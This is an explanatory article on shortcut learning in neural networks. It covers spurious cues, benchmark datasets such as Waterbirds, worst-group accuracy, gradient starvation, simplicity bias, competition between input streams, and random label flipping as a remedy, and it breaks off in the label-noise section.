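# Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks, and Training with Perturbed Labels or Missing Inputs to Prevent It

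## What shortcut learning is and how it is detected

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, relies on an easy cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. The network scores well on that data but fails when the cue is missing or misleading. The usual example comes from animal recognition. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. When the cow was on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for an involuntary sign to stop tapping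 its hoof.

Beery and her co-authors then used camera traps to measure the problem. These are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. They trained a classifier (a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) on images from ten sites in the American Southwest. It got 19.06% of new images from those sites wrong, and 41.04% of images from nine sites it had never seen, although the overall mix of species was similar. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, both errors fell by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the relative gap between old and new sites grew slightly. The background therefore probably explains only part of the gap, since lighting and camera type also differ between sites. A drop in accuracy at a new site shows that something the classifier learned didn't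 carry over, but identifying the cue requires data in which it is known in advance.

### Terms

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped under the name shortcut learning a set of failures that researchers had been treating separately, such as dataset bias and covariate shift. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change. It relies on a *spurious cue*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task, such as grass when the task is to recognize cows. The *core feature* is the one the designers want the network to use, such as the animal's appearance, and it keeps predicting the label when conditions change. *Out-of-distribution* data come from conditions that differ from those of the training data. A *deterministic shortcut* is a spurious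 cue that predicts the training label without exception, as when every cow in the training data stands on grass and nothing else does.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a later survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), made this more formal. It distinguishes input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended from those that are not. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Because a shortcut depends on what the model uses, a dataset can contain a spurious correlation without every network trained on it taking the shortcut. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat instead of the animal, the background would be the relevant feature and the animal would be the spurious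 cue.

The survey separates cues that exist in the world (waterbirds really do live near water) from cues introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. It also grades cues by strength. A "perfect" cue, or deterministic shortcut, occurs in every example of one class and in no other class. A "semi-perfect" cue occurs in only one class but not in all of its examples, and a "soft" cue can also occur in the wrong class. The grade matters because many remedies rely on examples where the cue is missing or appears with the wrong class.

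Researchers use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics, it describes a correlation that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on unseen data, because a human would not use it, or because it was socially or ethically harmful. All four objections apply to one well-known case, a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and then used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. But one objection can apply without the others. For example, a cue that is irrelevant to the task does not reduce accuracy if it holds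 everywhere the system is used. The definitions above combine irrelevance with failure to generalise.

### Why a held-out test set misses it

The standard way to test a classifier is to split the available data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This detects memorisation, because the network has never seen the test examples, but it can't detect a shortcut, because the cue the network relies on appears in both parts.

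Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a toy dataset where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three give the same answer on any test image from the same source, so even a larger test set of that kind cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

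When a cue matches the label in most examples but not all, the exceptions in the test set reveal the shortcut, but average accuracy hides them. If 95% of birds appear against the expected background, a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of them correctly.

### Datasets with a known cue

Researchers therefore build or pick datasets where they know the cue and can label it. Three such datasets recur in the work on label noise and missing inputs.

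Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the *Waterbirds* dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds from one photo collection onto landscapes from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the background is water or land. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups by label and background: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water, and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two groups are the *minority examples*, in which the spurious cue (the background) does not match the label. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

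*CelebA* is a set of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. This correlation occurs naturally in the photographs, so CelebA is a more realistic test than datasets where researchers create the correlation themselves. However, researchers can't manufacture more minority examples when they run short.

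*Dominoes* images stack two pictures, one above the other, like the halves of a domino. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joining a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a small photograph of a car or truck. The version most relevant here puts the digit above an image of a coat or a dress. The digit is the easy spurious cue and the clothing is the harder core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained on versions in which the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images. The digit is a soft cue at the first two levels and a deterministic shortcut at 100%. Different papers may use different data under the name "Dominoes". For example, *HSFM* (2026), a method for reducing reliance on spurious cues, uses cars and trucks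 with the digit underneath, and its training set pairs cars with the expected digit about 90% of the time.

### Measuring reliance on the cue

The first measurement is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by each combination of label and spurious cue. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Computing worst-group accuracy requires cue labels for the test images. Researchers often also use cue labels on a validation set (data kept aside for choosing settings), so a method described as needing no cue labels may still depend on them for tuning.

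The second is accuracy after shuffling one feature across the test examples. Shah and colleagues call it randomised accuracy. Let $S$ be the part of the input in question, say the digit. Keep each image's label $y$ and everything outside $S$, and replace the digit with one from another image picked at random:

$$(x^{S}, x^{\text{rest}}, y) \;\rightarrow\; (\bar{x}^{S}, x^{\text{rest}}, y)$$

The digit now carries no information about the label. If accuracy on a balanced two-class task drops to 50% when the digits move and doesn't change when the clothing moves, the network relies on the digit alone.

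The third is accuracy with one input stream alone. Researchers can blank out the digit and measure how well the network does with only the clothing, or the reverse. This is the natural test for models with several *modalities* (separate input streams such as audio, images, text or past motion).

A worked example shows how the three differ. Suppose the digit matches the label in 95% of images, the two labels are equally common, and the clothing is clear enough to read in 80% of images, whichever digit sits above it. Take three possible rules: follow the digit; follow the clothing but fall back on the digit when the clothing is unclear; follow the clothing and toss a coin when it is unclear. A rule that finds nothing it can use also tosses a coin. The expected accuracies, in per cent, are:

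| Rule | Same-source test | Worst group | Digit shuffled | Clothing shuffled | Clothing alone | Digit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 95 | 0 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| Clothing, then digit | 99 | 80 | 90 | 59 | 90 | 95 |
| Clothing, then coin toss | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

The rule that ignores the digit ranks last on the ordinary test, but worst-group accuracy puts the three rules in the order a designer would want. Accuracy with shuffled digits is informative only when compared with accuracy on the unshuffled data. Both clothing rules score 90% with shuffled digits, but one has dropped from 99% while the other has not changed.

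The clothing-alone column can't separate those two rules, because it measures what a network can do with the clothing, not what it does when the digit is also there. Real networks show the same difference. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples and got 38.4% accuracy in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had usable features for birds, since it had started from a network already trained on a large general image collection, but the background overrode them.

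Kirichenko and colleagues themselves point out another weakness of blanking. A network may treat a blacked-out top half as weak evidence for the digit 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Shuffling avoids this because every half is still a real digit or garment, and only the pairing is new.

Results from different papers aren't necessarily comparable, even when the papers use the same measurement. Ordinary training reached 73.8% accuracy in the worst group when Kirichenko and colleagues used their own 95% version of Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues. It is safer to judge a remedy by its gain over the baseline in its own paper.

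### Ordinary training, weight decay and Group DRO

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ over the $n$ training examples. The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong or unsure predictions. Every example has equal weight in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have about 1% of the weight.

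Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the size of the parameters, which pulls them towards zero. When $\lambda$ is large, the network can no longer fit every training example.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any group, $\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. It needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the spurious cue and annotate it.

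The algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step accordingly. Sagawa and colleagues found that this does little by itself in large networks. A large network can fit its whole training set, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce. On CelebA, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group with standard settings. With strong weight decay, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training reached 37.8%.

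Group DRO also needs minority examples, in which the shortcut fails. A deterministic shortcut leaves no such examples, and Steinmann and colleagues note that the method then can't correct the model. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) argue in *Shortcut Invariance* that this is common in medical imaging, where data pooled from several institutions may contain no counterexamples. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that need neither group labels nor counterexamples.

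### Perturbing the training data

Training-time augmentation means randomly altering examples during training, so that the network receives a different version of the same example on each pass. The alteration can be made in one of several places.

The familiar way to perturb training images is to change the input by cropping, flipping or shifting colours. This blocks only the cues that the changes disrupt. Beery and colleagues trained with all three, and the error at new sites was still double the error at the training sites. Pasting each bird onto a random landscape would remove the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, but only someone who already suspected the background would think of doing it.

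Changing the label leaves the input as it is and doesn't require knowing which feature is the spurious cue. But the label is then sometimes wrong for the core feature too, so it isn't obvious why this should reduce the model's reliance on the cue more than its reliance on the core feature.

Removing an input means blanking a whole input stream on some training steps, so that the network has to make its prediction without it. This requires streams that can be switched off separately, such as those from a camera and a microphone. The method cannot separate a cow from the grass under it in a single photograph, because both are in the same stream.

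One can also perturb a network's internal features. Pal and colleagues add the most noise to the dimensions that correlate most strongly with the label, because they hypothesize that these carry the shortcut.

"Label jitter" is a fairly common term for the second kind of change, but it covers several practices and has no agreed definition. Broadly, it means any random change to the training target while the input stays the same. For classes, the simplest case is *stochastic label noise*, which flips each label to another class with a fixed probability and redraws the flips for every batch (the small set of examples used in one training step). For numerical targets, it can mean adding a small random amount. Two related methods don't quite fit this definition. *Label smoothing* replaces a one-class target with a fixed mixture of that class and the uniform distribution, so it isn't random. *Mixup*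 trains on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels, so it changes the input too. People presumably group these methods together because they all make the target less clear-cut, but they affect shortcuts differently.

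## Why training favours the easiest cue

When a shortcut and a core feature both predict the training labels, a network can reduce its loss by using either one. The cues it ends up using depend on how fast it learns each one and how much error remains after it learns the first. Noisy labels and missing inputs both interfere with this process.

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Weights with larger gradients change faster.

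### A worked example with two cues

Logistic regression, a model with one weight per input, is enough to show the problem. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and give each example two inputs: a shortcut with value $3y$ and a core feature with value $y$. Both cues are always right, and they differ only in size. The model computes a score

$$s = w_1 \cdot 3y + w_2 \cdot y$$

and predicts the sign of $s$. The loss on each example is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. Since $y^2 = 1$, the product $ys$ equals $m = 3w_1 + w_2$ for every example, and gradient descent moves the weights at the speeds

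$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

If both weights start at zero, their initial speeds are 1.5 and 0.5. Both speeds share the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, so the ratio between them stays 3 to 1 throughout training, and the weights have the same ratio.

When the weights have reached 3 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature, the score for a positive example is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$. The shortcut contributes nine tenths of this score because its larger value made its weight grow faster, and that weight then multiplies the larger value. If the shortcut reverses, so that its value is $-3y$, the score for a positive example becomes $-9 + 1 = -8$. The model then gets every answer wrong, even though it learned to use the core feature in the right direction.

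More training doesn't help. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a 2022 survey, explains that gradient descent with very small steps pushes linear models towards the maximum-margin solution, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes for a given size of weights. The same holds for fully connected networks with several linear layers. In this example, the maximum-margin weights are in a ratio of exactly 3 to 1. Switching to another loss that depends only on the score doesn't help either, because every training example still pushes the weights along the same 3-to-1 line.

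### Gradient starvation

The shared factor $1/(1+e^m)$ also explains why the core feature stays weak. It falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.00005 when $m$ reaches 10. Most of $m$ comes from the shortcut, so the shortcut removes the error that the model would otherwise use to learn the core feature. The table compares the core weight in the example with the core weight the same model would learn without the shortcut. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for very small steps.

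| Training time | Core weight, shortcut present | Core weight, shortcut absent | Score of a positive example when the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | -1.7 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 | -3.7 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.57 | -5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 6.90 | -7.4 |

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave this effect the name *gradient starvation*. They studied a cue that is more frequent instead of larger. Every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so both are perfectly informative. Suppose training stops when the network is at least $1-\delta$ confident on every example of the class. They proved that its confidence on an example containing only the second feature is then at most

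$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log((1-\delta)/\delta)}}.$$

If a tenth of the examples contain the second feature and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence from that feature alone is at most 72%, even though the feature predicts the label correctly every time it appears in training.

In an experiment on photographs, researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture before training an ordinary deep network. The network classified all the test images correctly when they were altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to rely on brightness, even though the ears and whiskers were still there in the training pictures.

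Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition of the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They treated a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters and split what it can learn into separate features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, when two features differ in strength and some examples contain a little of both. By this definition, the two cues in the worked example count as a single feature because they never vary separately.

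If starvation is the cause, preventing the gradient from vanishing should let the network learn the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with *spectral decoupling*, which penalises large scores so that the network can't drive the loss to zero by scoring one cue ever more strongly. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that identifies every digit correctly can reach only 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80 to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

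The network trained with the penalty had still learned the shortcut. On coloured images with no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, so both were using colour. Ordinary training had made the network completely confident in predictions based on colour, while the penalty kept that confidence low enough for the digit's shape to override them. A remedy may therefore work without removing the shortcut, as long as the network also learns the core feature well enough to outweigh it.

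This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions. The penalty also needs some variation in the data to work. It couldn't change the 3-to-1 ratio in the worked example, where the two cues never disagree. Colored MNIST does have such variation, because the colour is wrong for at least a tenth of the training images.

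Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. If the strongest features also predict the label at test time, ignoring weaker ones keeps the network from learning patterns that occur only in the training set. On CelebA, a variant of spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

### Predictivity and availability

The shortcut in the worked example is easy for a network to extract from the input, which is an advantage regardless of how often it is right. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties. It calls how often a cue indicates the correct training label its *predictivity*, and how easily a network can extract the cue from the input its *availability*. The paper points out that feature strength in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two.

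To vary them independently, they generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut and a core feature. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut's sign matched it equally often or less. They embedded both numbers in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. In other runs, they made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through more layers of a random network.

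It makes sense to use the shortcut to some extent on such data, because it adds a little information. The researchers therefore measured *shortcut bias*, which is the trained network's reliance on the shortcut minus the statistically best classifier's reliance on it. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even if it was right less often than the other cue.

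Deeper networks had more shortcut bias in experiments that held the data fixed, with a shortcut that was 64 times as large as the core feature and predicted the correct label 85% of the time. Networks with only linear units were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) was enough to produce a bias.

This result probably differs from the worked example, in which a linear model relies heavily on the larger cue, because the data are different. When both cues are always right, many weightings classify every example correctly, and gradient descent settles on one that depends on the cues' sizes. When each cue is sometimes wrong, the loss has a single best weighting. Making a cue 64 times larger then makes its best weight 64 times smaller, so a linear model that trains for long enough ends up making the same predictions, but this no longer holds if the shortcut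 is always right.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and enlarged the circle to make it more available. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was the less reliable cue. This may partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

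How much can size compensate for unreliability? Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derived a formula for the first phase of training in a two-layer network. Let $v_c$ be the core feature of class $c$ and $v_s$ a spurious cue, both as directions in the input. Their contributions to the network's output grow in proportion to

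$$\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_c$ the number in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ the number in that class with the cue, and $n_{c',s}$ the number in the other class with the same cue. Availability enters through the squared size, and predictivity through the difference between the two counts.

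Suppose the classes are balanced, each has its own usual cue, and the cue is three times as large as the core feature and right 95% of the time. The cue's contribution then grows $9 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 8.1$ times as fast as the core feature's. It would grow faster even if the cue were right only 56% of the time. A few minority examples, where the cue is wrong, therefore do little to slow the shortcut at the start. The network's early output favours the wrong class for these examples, and some remedies use this to find them.

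A visual cue can be available even if it covers very little of the image. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Within each class, the changed pixel had the same position and colour in every image. They chose each pixel so that the change was large and varied little from image to image. Training on these images cut ResNet-18's accuracy on normal test images from 94.01% to 15.56%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This fits a second result by Yang and colleagues, that if a spurious cue has much less noise relative to its size than the core feature, the network's output on majority examples comes to depend almost entirely on the cue.

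The one-pixel experiment shows that learning speed can't fully explain why networks rely on the easiest cue. A network trained on the normal images classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly, so a good solution existed that didn't depend on the pixel. But when the researchers continued training such a network on the altered images, it still came to rely on the pixel, even though it had already learned the core feature.

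### Simplicity bias when all cues are reliable

Another way to study availability is to make every cue perfectly predictive and see which one the network uses. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did this with pictures of simple shapes. In the training set, colour, shape, size and orientation changed together, so each identified the label on its own. The test images mixed these attributes freely. If a network gives a test image the label that matches its colour when its shape and size match other labels, the network is using colour.

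They trained three quite different designs, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random starting weights. All of them relied mainly on colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer depended on it so completely that their accuracy for the other attributes fell to 33.3%, no better than guessing among three classes. The convolutional network also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation.

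On photographs of faces, all three designs relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less exclusively. Those three attributes didn't fully account for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled. When the researchers left the dominant cue out of the training design, the networks relied on another instead, which was size for the shapes and gender for the faces. Removing only the strongest shortcut may therefore just shift the network to the next one.

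Scimeca and colleagues explained the ordering by the number of possible solutions instead of the speed of learning. A cue with a short description, such as colour, corresponds to many more settings of the network's weights than a complicated one, so training is more likely to reach one of them. Their estimates of each cue's complexity correlated well with the networks' preferences. The two explanations are compatible, since a simple cue may be both quick to learn and available through many weight settings.

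*Simplicity bias* is the tendency to learn simple rules first, or to learn only those. Shah and colleagues, who introduced the digit-and-photograph images behind Dominoes, measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data using that cue alone. The boundary needs one piece if the positive examples lie on one side and the negative examples on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

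In one artificial dataset, one simple cue and 249 banded cues each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 banded cues across the test examples did not affect how well the network separated the classes, but shuffling the simple cue reduced its performance to chance. The result was similar for images that paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

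Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the simple cue predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the banded cues predicted it perfectly. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and reached about 95%. Changing the step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't alter this. Neither adversarial training (training on examples altered to fool the network) nor combining several networks led to the complex cues being used in the team's datasets.

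A pretrained network, like the Waterbirds one that still recognised birds on grey backgrounds, may already have the core features. If so, its reliance on a shortcut comes partly from how it combines its features.

### The same race between input streams

A model with several input streams can take a shortcut by relying on one stream and neglecting the rest. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures can often answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture. Similarly, a robot with the copycat problem repeats its previous action instead of responding to the scene.

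Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed the *greedy learner hypothesis*: a model with several streams comes to rely on the stream it can learn from fastest, and then largely stops learning from the others. They studied networks with one branch per stream and connections that pass information between the branches. To measure how much a branch gains from the other stream, they replaced the incoming information with its average over the training set and recorded the loss of accuracy. If $A$ is the branch's normal accuracy and $A'$ its accuracy after the replacement, then the *conditional utilization rate* of the other stream is

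$$u = \frac{A-A'}{A}.$$

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth images, so the rate for depth was 0.63. The depth branch lost 1% without information from the colour video, so the rate for colour was 0.01.

A low rate may mean only that the colour video adds nothing to the depth images, not that the network failed to learn something useful. Wu and colleagues therefore intervened in training. They tracked how fast the network was learning from each stream, using the size of the gradients relative to the weights, and steered it towards the underused stream when the two speeds diverged. This improved accuracy on new data for all three datasets, including the gestures, so the networks had been leaving useful information unused.

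*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation for why a network trained on two streams together sometimes does worse than the best network trained on only one. It analyses *late fusion*, in which each stream has its own encoder (the part that turns raw input into features) and the features are combined only at the end. In the paper's artificial data, each stream usually identifies the class but is occasionally too weak to do so alone, so a good network needs both.

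In one theoretical model, a network trained on a single input stream provably learns that stream's features, but when streams are trained jointly, only some of the encoders learn good features. Which stream succeeds depends on how well it happens to match its encoder's random starting weights. The model's units respond very weakly to small inputs, so a slight initial advantage grows quickly. Once one stream predicts the label, the loss is low and the other stream's encoder receives little gradient.

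Their experiment with product images and text descriptions showed the same pattern. The researchers froze the image encoder from a jointly trained network and tested how well it could support classification on its own. Accuracy dropped to zero for some product classes that an image-only network could recognise.

Chance decides the outcome here because the two streams in the theory are about equally strong, so only the random starting weights can separate them. Scimeca and colleagues saw the same order of cues from every random start because colour and orientation differ so much in availability that the starting weights hardly matter.

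### When the network learns the less useful stream first

The greedy learner hypothesis says that the fastest stream dominates. The *theory of unimodal bias* goes further and shows that the fastest stream needn't be the most useful one. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, wrote out its equations for a small linear network with late fusion. If each stream is a single number, the prediction is

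$$\hat y = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2,$$

where $a_k$ is the weight in the encoder of stream $k$ and $b_k$ is its weight after fusion. When training minimises squared error, the gradient descent step for $a_1$ is proportional to

$$b_1\,(c_1 - a_1b_1v_1 - a_2b_2c_{12}).$$

Here $c_1$ is the average of $yx_1$, $v_1$ the average of $x_1^2$, and $c_{12}$ the average of $x_1x_2$. The step for $b_1$ has the same form with $a_1$ in front, and the steps for stream 2 follow the same pattern. Since each weight's step is multiplied by the other weight in its stream, learning starts slowly when all weights are near zero, and then accelerates. The stream with the larger $c_k$ accelerates first. But a stream's usefulness on its own is the amount by which it can reduce the average squared error, $c_k^2/v_k$, which also depends on how noisy the stream is.

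For example, let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Stream 1 is $2y$ plus noise with variance 4, and stream 2 is $y$ plus independent noise with variance 0.25. Then:

| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pull on the weights, $c_k$ | 2 | 1 |
| Average squared value, $v_k$ | 8 | 1.25 |
| Average squared error using this stream alone | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The network learns stream 1 first because its signal is larger, although stream 2 would have left less than half as much error. Once the network uses stream 1 ($a_1b_1 = 0.25$), the pull towards stream 2 falls from 1 to $1 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, so the network starts to learn the less noisy stream at half the rate. If training continues, this small network eventually uses both streams, its error falls to about 0.17, and stream 2 gets eight times the weight of stream 1.

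This is called *superficial modality preference*. Fernando and colleagues showed it in a small simulation, where the error fell less when the network learned its first stream than when it learned its second.

According to the theory, the deeper in the network the streams meet, the longer the network uses only one of them. A network with more parameters than it needs to fit the training data may never start using the other, presumably because it can fit the remaining examples with the first stream alone. So late fusion, which makes it easy to switch a stream off, can also make the imbalance worse.

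### Which results have proofs

Several of these results are theorems, but each applies to a simplified network.

| Result | Network | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| A frequent feature limits confidence in a rarer one (Tachet des Combes and colleagues) | One hidden ReLU layer | Classes are linearly separable, and each hidden unit initially responds to one class |
| A stronger feature weakens the response to another (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Very wide network, treated as linear in its parameters | Two classes and two weakly coupled features |
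| The network relies on the linear cue and neglects the banded one (Shah and colleagues) | One hidden ReLU layer | One linear cue, one three-band cue, and noise |
| Availability biases ReLU networks but not linear ones (Hermann and colleagues) | Two layers, very wide | Small variance within each class, and an approximation to ReLU |
| A large, frequent spurious cue dominates early output (Yang and colleagues) | Two layers, squared error | Core and spurious features lie in separate directions |
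| Joint training neglects some streams (Huang and colleagues) | Late fusion with one-layer encoders | Smoothed ReLU units and a fixed final layer |
| Deeper fusion prolongs reliance on one stream (theory of unimodal bias) | Linear networks | Extends to nonlinear networks only in certain settings |

The greedy learner hypothesis rests on experiments, as does the link Scimeca and colleagues drew between a cue's complexity and which cues networks rely on. Even "feature" is hard to define, because nobody can list the separate features of an ordinary photograph in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why earlier demonstrations had used partly artificial datasets. They rigorously defined simplicity bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

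No theorem in the table covers a large modern network trained in the usual way. But standard image networks behave as the theorems predict when researchers build the cues into the data, which is the argument for applying the theorems more widely.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence above is from 2018 to 2024. Newer work broadly supports the account for models with several inputs, but also complicates it. Fernando and colleagues tested the idea that input streams the network learns from slowly need extra help. Their method gives each stream its own prediction task and adds a penalty for whichever stream is furthest from the best it could do alone. If the network learns faster from audio than from images, for example, the penalty applies to the image stream until it catches up. On standard benchmarks, this produced more balanced models than earlier balancing methods did,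 as one would expect if differences in learning speed cause part of the problem.

Reliance on particular streams also persists in current language models that accept images and audio. *Tri-PvP* (2026) gave two such models conflicting evidence in different streams, then trained linear classifiers on their internal activity to detect which stream each model favoured. Bias towards images was easy to detect, and bias towards audio was the hardest. The signal appeared in early layers of both models. It grew stronger towards the middle and later layers in Gemma4, but was almost at full strength within the first few layers in Qwen2.5. Because the measurements were taken after training, they don't show whether competition between streams during training produced the bias.

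*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) instead attributes the loss of a stream to the layers that merge the streams, where the same units handle features from more than one stream. The bias towards simple solutions encourages this sharing, which can entangle noise from one stream with useful features from another. Training the neglected stream's encoder to imitate the features of a surviving stream helped separate the noise from the useful features and prevented the collapse. If this explanation is right, giving a slow stream more time to learn may not be enough, because the merging layers can still mix its useful features with noise.

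## Random label noise and what it does to a shortcut

The simplest way to change the labels is to make some of them wrong at random. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this in *DisturbLabel* to reduce overfitting, where a network fits chance patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones. They weren't studying shortcuts, but later researchers tried the same method against shortcuts, with mixed results.

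### Flipping class labels

DisturbLabel adds one step to ordinary training. For each example in a batch, the program decides with probability $\alpha$ whether to disturb the label. If it does, it draws a new label uniformly from all $C$ classes, and the network trains on that label as if it were correct. The next time the same example comes up, the program starts again from the correct label. For an example whose true class is $c$, the label $\tilde y$ used in training has the distribution

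$$P(\tilde y = c) = 1-\frac{C-1}{C}\,\alpha, \qquad P(\tilde y = i) = \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for each other class } i.$$

The draw can return the true class, so fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels are wrong. Seo, Lee and Han (2022) brought the method to shortcuts in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, using a slightly different rule. With probability $\rho$, they replaced the label with one of the $K-1$ wrong classes, chosen uniformly at random. On a two-class task, a noise rate of 20% therefore gives 10% wrong labels under DisturbLabel and 20% under the later rule. The rest of this section uses the later rule.

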